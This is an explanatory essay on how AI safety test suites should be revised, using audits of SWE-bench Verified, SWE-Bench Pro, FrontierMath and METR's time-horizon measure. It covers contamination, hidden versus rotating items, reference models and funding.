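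SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. An AI model writes a fix for a real bug, and automated tests check whether it works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and the reviews found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of these problems. Most often, the tests required a detail that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so a correct fix failed.

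That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the set. If nobody could solve those fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84 percent, only 3 points above the best model. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested had been trained on some of the answers. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's ID number, reproduced the fix, including the line numbers.

OpenAI told other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test from Scale AI. It withdrew that advice less than five months later, on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3 percent, so models must have been passing some of the broken ones. Some tasks had tests lax enough to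 pass an incomplete fix.

The second test, FrontierMath, is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version after an audit found errors in 42 percent of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 of the 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed. Among the 50 hardest, called Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 and removed 7. If each of those errors made the right answer count as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62 percent on the old Tier 4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed similar.

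METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon from a curve fitted to its success rates on tasks of different lengths. METR (2026) explains that its calculation had included an extra term that penalized steep curves. This made every curve slightly too shallow and overstated the strongest models' horizons. Removing the term on March 3 cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent and changed older models' horizons by less, so progress now looks slightly slower.

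| Revision | Effect on scores | Comparison with older scores |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI drops SWE-bench Verified, February 2026 | No corrected scores | Lost in OpenAI's own reporting, since the replacement failed too |
| METR corrects its formula, March 2026 | Up to 20% lower for recent models | Kept, because METR recalculated every model |
| Epoch corrects FrontierMath, June 2026 | Higher for all models | Kept for the models that Epoch ran again |

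Epoch still publishes SWE-bench Verified scores, labeled "Flawed". But Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports a major upgrade in February 2026 to the software through which models work on the problems, so some of any rise in scores around that date may come from the upgrade.

METR's repair took the least work. It had kept each model's results, so it could apply the corrected formula to all of them without running anything again. Similarly, if the operator of a safety suite stores every response and the judge turns out to be wrong, a better judge can grade the old responses, including those of models that no longer exist.

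### Collecting failures and grouping them

Revisions to a safety suite should start with failures in real use, as the small overlap test did. The operator can wait for reports from users, journalists and developers, or search for failures itself. Reports take little effort to collect and concern harm that somebody noticed, but they leave out failures that nobody recognized. Yu and colleagues suggest sampling real conversations, which they acknowledge raises privacy problems, and setting up a portal where outsiders can submit failures and get credit for them.

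Comparing reported failures with a random sample of conversations shows how much the reports miss. Suppose an operator has 300 reported failures and also reads 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, which contain 20 failures. If 12 of those 20 are of a kind that no report mentions, the reports are a poor guide to how to revise the suite.

The operator then has to find out which failures the suite already covers. The simplest way is to run the model that failed on the existing items most like the failure. If it fails those too, the suite was already measuring the problem, but if it passes them, the suite has a gap.

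Failures can be grouped by topic or by how they happened. Topics are easier to assign, and most suites already have them, but they can hide important differences between failures. Yu and colleagues cite research in which prompts labeled "violent wrongdoing" split into distinct groups, such as planning an attack and role-playing in a story. A model might handle one group well and another badly. In 2009, IIHS researchers sorted crashes by the pattern of damage. If they had sorted them by what the car hit, small overlap crashes would have been scattered among trees, poles and other cars.

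To check the grouping, two people can sort the same 100 failures separately. If they disagree about 30 of them, the group sizes depend more on who did the sorting than on the models. Even when they agree, a group's size can't settle whether to add items, just as it couldn't for types of crash.

### Writing the new items

Operators can turn real failures into test items, write new items from scratch, or have an AI model produce variations on a few examples. Real failures are realistic, but the developer whose model failed has probably seen them and may have trained on them. Variations take little work to produce, but they add much less information than separate prompts. Writing from scratch takes the most work and may produce items that don't resemble anything users do.

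The flaws in the coding tests are a reason to write new test items instead of reusing existing material. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro took their problems from the history of real software projects. The programmers who wrote the original tests wanted to check one particular change, not every acceptable solution, and they had often settled the details in long discussions that the model never saw. OpenAI now recommends that experienced developers write problems specifically for testing models. For a safety suite, a reasonable compromise is to have people write new prompts designed to cause the same kinds of failure seen in real use.

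Before seeing any responses, the writer should also state what would count as a violation. A second person can then grade a few sample responses from that statement alone. If the two disagree on the grades, the item isn't ready.

### Piloting on current models

Next, the operator runs the new items on current models from several developers before announcing anything, so that no developer can prepare for the baseline. Items that every model fails need the closest look, because the item or the judge may be faulty.

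Reading only the failures misses wrong answers that passed, though. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that o3 struggled with, so it couldn't show how often the tests for the other 362 accepted a wrong solution. A safety operator who reads only the responses marked as violations will find the judge's false alarms but never a harmful answer that it passed.

OpenAI's later audit used an automated filter on all 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro's public set, and it flagged 286. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final call, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. The agent review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249. The two reviews differed most over tests that were too lax, which the engineers found in 9.4 percent of all the tasks and the agent review found in 4.1 percent. If AI reviewers have the same weakness with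 safety items, an operator who relied on them alone would tend to miss the items that let harmful answers through.

An operator with limited money can start by checking a random sample of items, but it shouldn't rely on the errors that people happen to report. Before its audit, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2 percent of FrontierMath problems and cautiously assumed 10 percent. The true rate was more than four times that. A thorough check of 100 randomly chosen items would have exposed the problem. If 6 of the 100 are bad, the rate in the whole set is probably between 2 and 13 percent, and the operator can then decide whether to check the rest.

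The pilot should also test the scoring rule. METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the new results were strictly better, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve, and without them the curve became steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length. An operator can run a similar check by changing a few violations to passes and confirming that the grade doesn't get worse.

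### Public or hidden items

SWE-bench Verified is strong evidence against relying on public test items. Its problems came from open-source code that many developers use for training, so models could be trained on them without anyone cheating. OpenAI first noticed the contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning included details from the project's release notes that weren't in the problem.

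A model can score differently on public and hidden items without having trained on the public ones. About 15 percent of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out usually changes a model's time horizon by no more than 10 percent. Removing them cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40 percent, from about 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the difference came from a group of five AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR suspects a handful of tasks had a large influence on the result.

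Fewer people can find the mistakes in hidden test items. FrontierMath's errors remained for about a year and a half after its announcement in November 2024. But the errors in SWE-bench Verified remained about as long, even though anyone could read its items, so publishing the items doesn't guarantee that somebody checks them.

The evidence favors keeping most items hidden and publishing enough examples for outsiders to judge their quality. Epoch, for example, publishes 12 of its 338 problems. The operator should also pay independent experts to check the hidden items under a confidentiality agreement. To stop items from leaking during a test, METR runs open models only through providers that promise not to keep copies of its private tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

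### Fixed or rotating sets

A fixed test set keeps scores comparable as long as it stays hidden and uncorrupted. A rotating set uses new items each round, so leaked items soon go out of use and do less damage. But new items can change a model's score even when the model is the same. If an unchanged model breaks the rules on 4 percent of prompts, its rates on two batches of 1,000 items could differ by 1.7 points through chance alone.

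Rotation also requires new items and new checking every round. In mathematics, for example, Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes experts meeting at Harvard for two days to grade AI models' proofs, some of which were borderline acceptable. Epoch AI instead built a test from 68 unsolved problems, so there are no known answers to leak, and a computer checks each proof. Safety testing has no equivalent, because no program can prove that an answer about self-harm was appropriate.

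A mix of fixed and new items works best for most safety suites. If a suite keeps 4,000 of its 5,000 hidden items and replaces the other 1,000 each year, the fixed items show the trend and the new ones show whether it extends to unfamiliar items. If a model improves every year on the fixed items but not on the new ones, the fixed items have probably leaked, or the model's developer has trained for their style.

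### Setting a date

The operator has to decide how much warning to give developers. Corrections shouldn't wait long, because the wrong scores stay in use until they are replaced. On May 11, Epoch AI posted a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It promised new scores after people had checked the flags, and published them a month later. METR corrected its figures first and published its full explanation 17 days afterward. Both approaches are defensible, but Epoch's gave readers an earlier reason to stop quoting the old numbers.

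There is a case for giving notice before adding harder items, since they don't make published scores wrong and developers need time to respond. That case is weaker than it is for cars, because a developer can retrain a model in weeks or months, while a carmaker may have to wait for a redesign. Notice can also lead to narrow fixes. If an operator announces that it will add long conversations about self-harm, developers may train on those and ignore long conversations about violence.

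The operator can give developers a fair chance by announcing the date, the hazards and the scoring rules while keeping the items and their format hidden. It can also keep a few variations unannounced. If a model does much better than the pilot models did on the announced kind of item, but no better on the variations, its developer has probably prepared specifically for that kind of item.

### Running the old and new versions side by side

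Suppose a suite has 4,000 items, and a reference model that the operator keeps unchanged breaks the rules on 3.0 percent of them. The operator adds 1,000 harder items, and the reference model's violation rate rises to 4.5 percent. A developer then releases a new model, which has a violation rate of 4.0 percent on the expanded suite.

The violation rate rose from 3.0 to 4.0 percent because the test got harder. The new model is better than the reference model, which scored 4.5 percent on the same items. A headline reporting only the rise would be true but misleading, so the operator should never print scores from different versions together without the reference model's score on both.

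The overall figure still leaves out something important. Here are two ways in which a new model could score 4.0 percent:

| Model | 4,000 old items | 1,000 new items | All 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3.0% | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| New model, case A | 2.5% | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| New model, case B | 1.5% | 14.0% | 4.0% |

In case A, the new model is slightly better on both the old and new items. In case B, it has halved its failures on the old items but does worse than the reference on the new ones, like a car that was strengthened on only one side. Publishing the two columns separately takes no extra work and gives a buyer far more information than the total does.

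Chance can also produce a gap between two models. The reference breaks the rules on 225 items and the new model on 200, and whether that gap of 25 is convincing depends on how many failures they share. If both fail the same 150 items, the reference alone fails another 75 and the new model alone fails another 50, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors, which is just enough to be convincing. If they share only 50 failures, those numbers become 175 and 150, and the difference is about 1.4 standard errors.

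People will also want to know what the new model would have scored on the old version. Dividing its new score by the ratio of the reference's scores (4.5 ÷ 3.0, or 1.5) gives 2.7 percent, and subtracting the reference's increase of 1.5 points gives 2.5 percent. The true figure is 2.5 percent in case A and 1.5 percent in case B. Neither conversion can replace running the new model on the old items.

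METR's January revision shows how badly a conversion based on a single reference model can go wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes on the old tasks. Converting that figure using GPT-5, whose time horizon rose 55 percent on the new tasks, would have predicted about 448 minutes. Using an early GPT-4, whose time horizon fell 35 percent, would have predicted about 187. When METR ran Opus 4.5 on the new tasks, it measured 320 minutes.

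An operator therefore needs several reference models, weak and strong, from different developers. Anyone should be able to download them, because a developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. The operator should also record exact versions, as Yu and colleagues advise, since even slightly different settings can change a score.

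METR changed its tasks and its testing software together. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. Two of the five, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software, but most of the change in time horizons came from the new tasks. A safety operator that replaces both its test items and its judge should similarly run the new judge on the old responses first.

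Even so, readers can mistake a change in the test for a change in the pace of AI progress. Time horizons since 2023 appeared to double every 131 days on the new tasks, instead of every 165 on the old ones. METR attributed the difference to a slightly different mix of tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the update, called the faster estimate of AI progress the most relevant news. The post was partly right, because horizons on the old tasks had already been doubling every 109 days since 2024, faster than the long-run seven months. But the further drop to 89 days on the new tasks came mostly from the revision.

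### Retiring saturated items

Once every current model passes an item, running it costs money but no longer helps distinguish between them. Removing the item makes the remaining score more informative, but it also changes every failure rate. If the operator in the example drops 1,000 items that neither model fails, the reference model's failure rate rises from 4.5 to 5.6 percent and the new model's from 4.0 to 5.0 percent. It is therefore best to retire items separately from adding new ones, and to publish the rates before and after.

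The argument for keeping old items is that models can get worse. Retraining a model to be more helpful may undo a protection that everyone had taken for granted. The operator can move retired items into a separate pass-or-fail check, outside the main score, and run it on each new release. If a model fails several of them, the operator retired those items too early.

A revised suite can quickly become saturated again. METR's January revision raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the expanded set as nearly saturated, and since May it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4 in the week of its release. An operator who waits for saturation before writing new items will spend much of the time with a test that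 can't distinguish the best models.

### One shared suite or several

A single suite gives buyers one scale for comparison and developers a clear target. Several suites are harder to design for, and each can reveal problems the others miss, as when IIHS found a weakness in the F-150 that NHTSA's five-star rating hadn't shown. But a developer can then advertise whichever result makes it look best.

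Independence matters more than the number of suites. SWE-Bench Pro drew its problems from the same kind of source as SWE-bench Verified and had many of the same flaws, so it was a less independent check than it seemed. A second safety suite whose prompts come from the same suppliers would add little. The best arrangement seems to be one shared suite for comparing models, plus at least one smaller suite built by different people using different methods. If the two rank the same models in very different orders, at least one of them isn't measuring what buyers think it measures.

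### Who should run and pay for it

Insurers are unusually good sponsors for IIHS. They gain from accurate ratings because they pay when people are hurt in crashes, and they have no stake in which carmaker does best. An AI equivalent would need insurers that cover harm caused by AI systems. Those insurers would have to know how often such harm occurs, which only developers can currently work out. They would also have little reason to care about harm that never leads to a claim, such as a chatbot misleading voters.

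A government institute can spend public money on harms that nobody insures against, and it may get access to models before release, as UK AISI did with Astra. It can also supply tools for everybody else, such as Inspect, the software METR switched to. But governments are open to lobbying, and NHTSA's rating updates were delayed by a year after carmakers complained. A government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed may also be reluctant to publish a bad grade for one of them.

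Industry consortia have money, expertise and cooperation from developers, but the companies being graded help run the program, and AILuminate has left out results at developers' request.

FrontierMath is an example of a benchmark funded by a single developer. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems, and can see all of their questions and all but 50 of their solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about it. Epoch has acknowledged that it should have been more open. It is free to test any company's models and publish the results, and an Anthropic model led when the corrected version came out, so there is no sign that Epoch tilted the ranking. But OpenAI could study problems that its competitors couldn't,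 and no one outside the company can tell whether that helped its scores.

An auditor checks whether one company has met its obligations under a law or a voluntary agreement. The result may stay confidential, and an audit doesn't by itself let a buyer compare two models. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardized protocols, but it doesn't prescribe a shared suite with published grades. Auditors could still make a shared suite more trustworthy by confirming that the model a company submitted is the one it sells and that test prompts haven't entered the model's training data, neither of which an outside tester can check alone. But if the company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid reporting problems.

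No sponsor is as well placed to fund AI safety tests as insurers are to fund IIHS, so a mix of sponsors is probably the best substitute. Governments, large customers and developers could pay into a common fund for several years at a time, with no right to see hidden test items or approve results. The test suite's operator would test models through the same paid service that customers use, where the terms allow it, and publish every grade.

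The fund also has to cover maintenance. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 separate reviews by engineers, and its audit of SWE-Bench Pro took 1,430. All of this work was on existing tests, and after each audit OpenAI recommended that developers stop using the benchmark.
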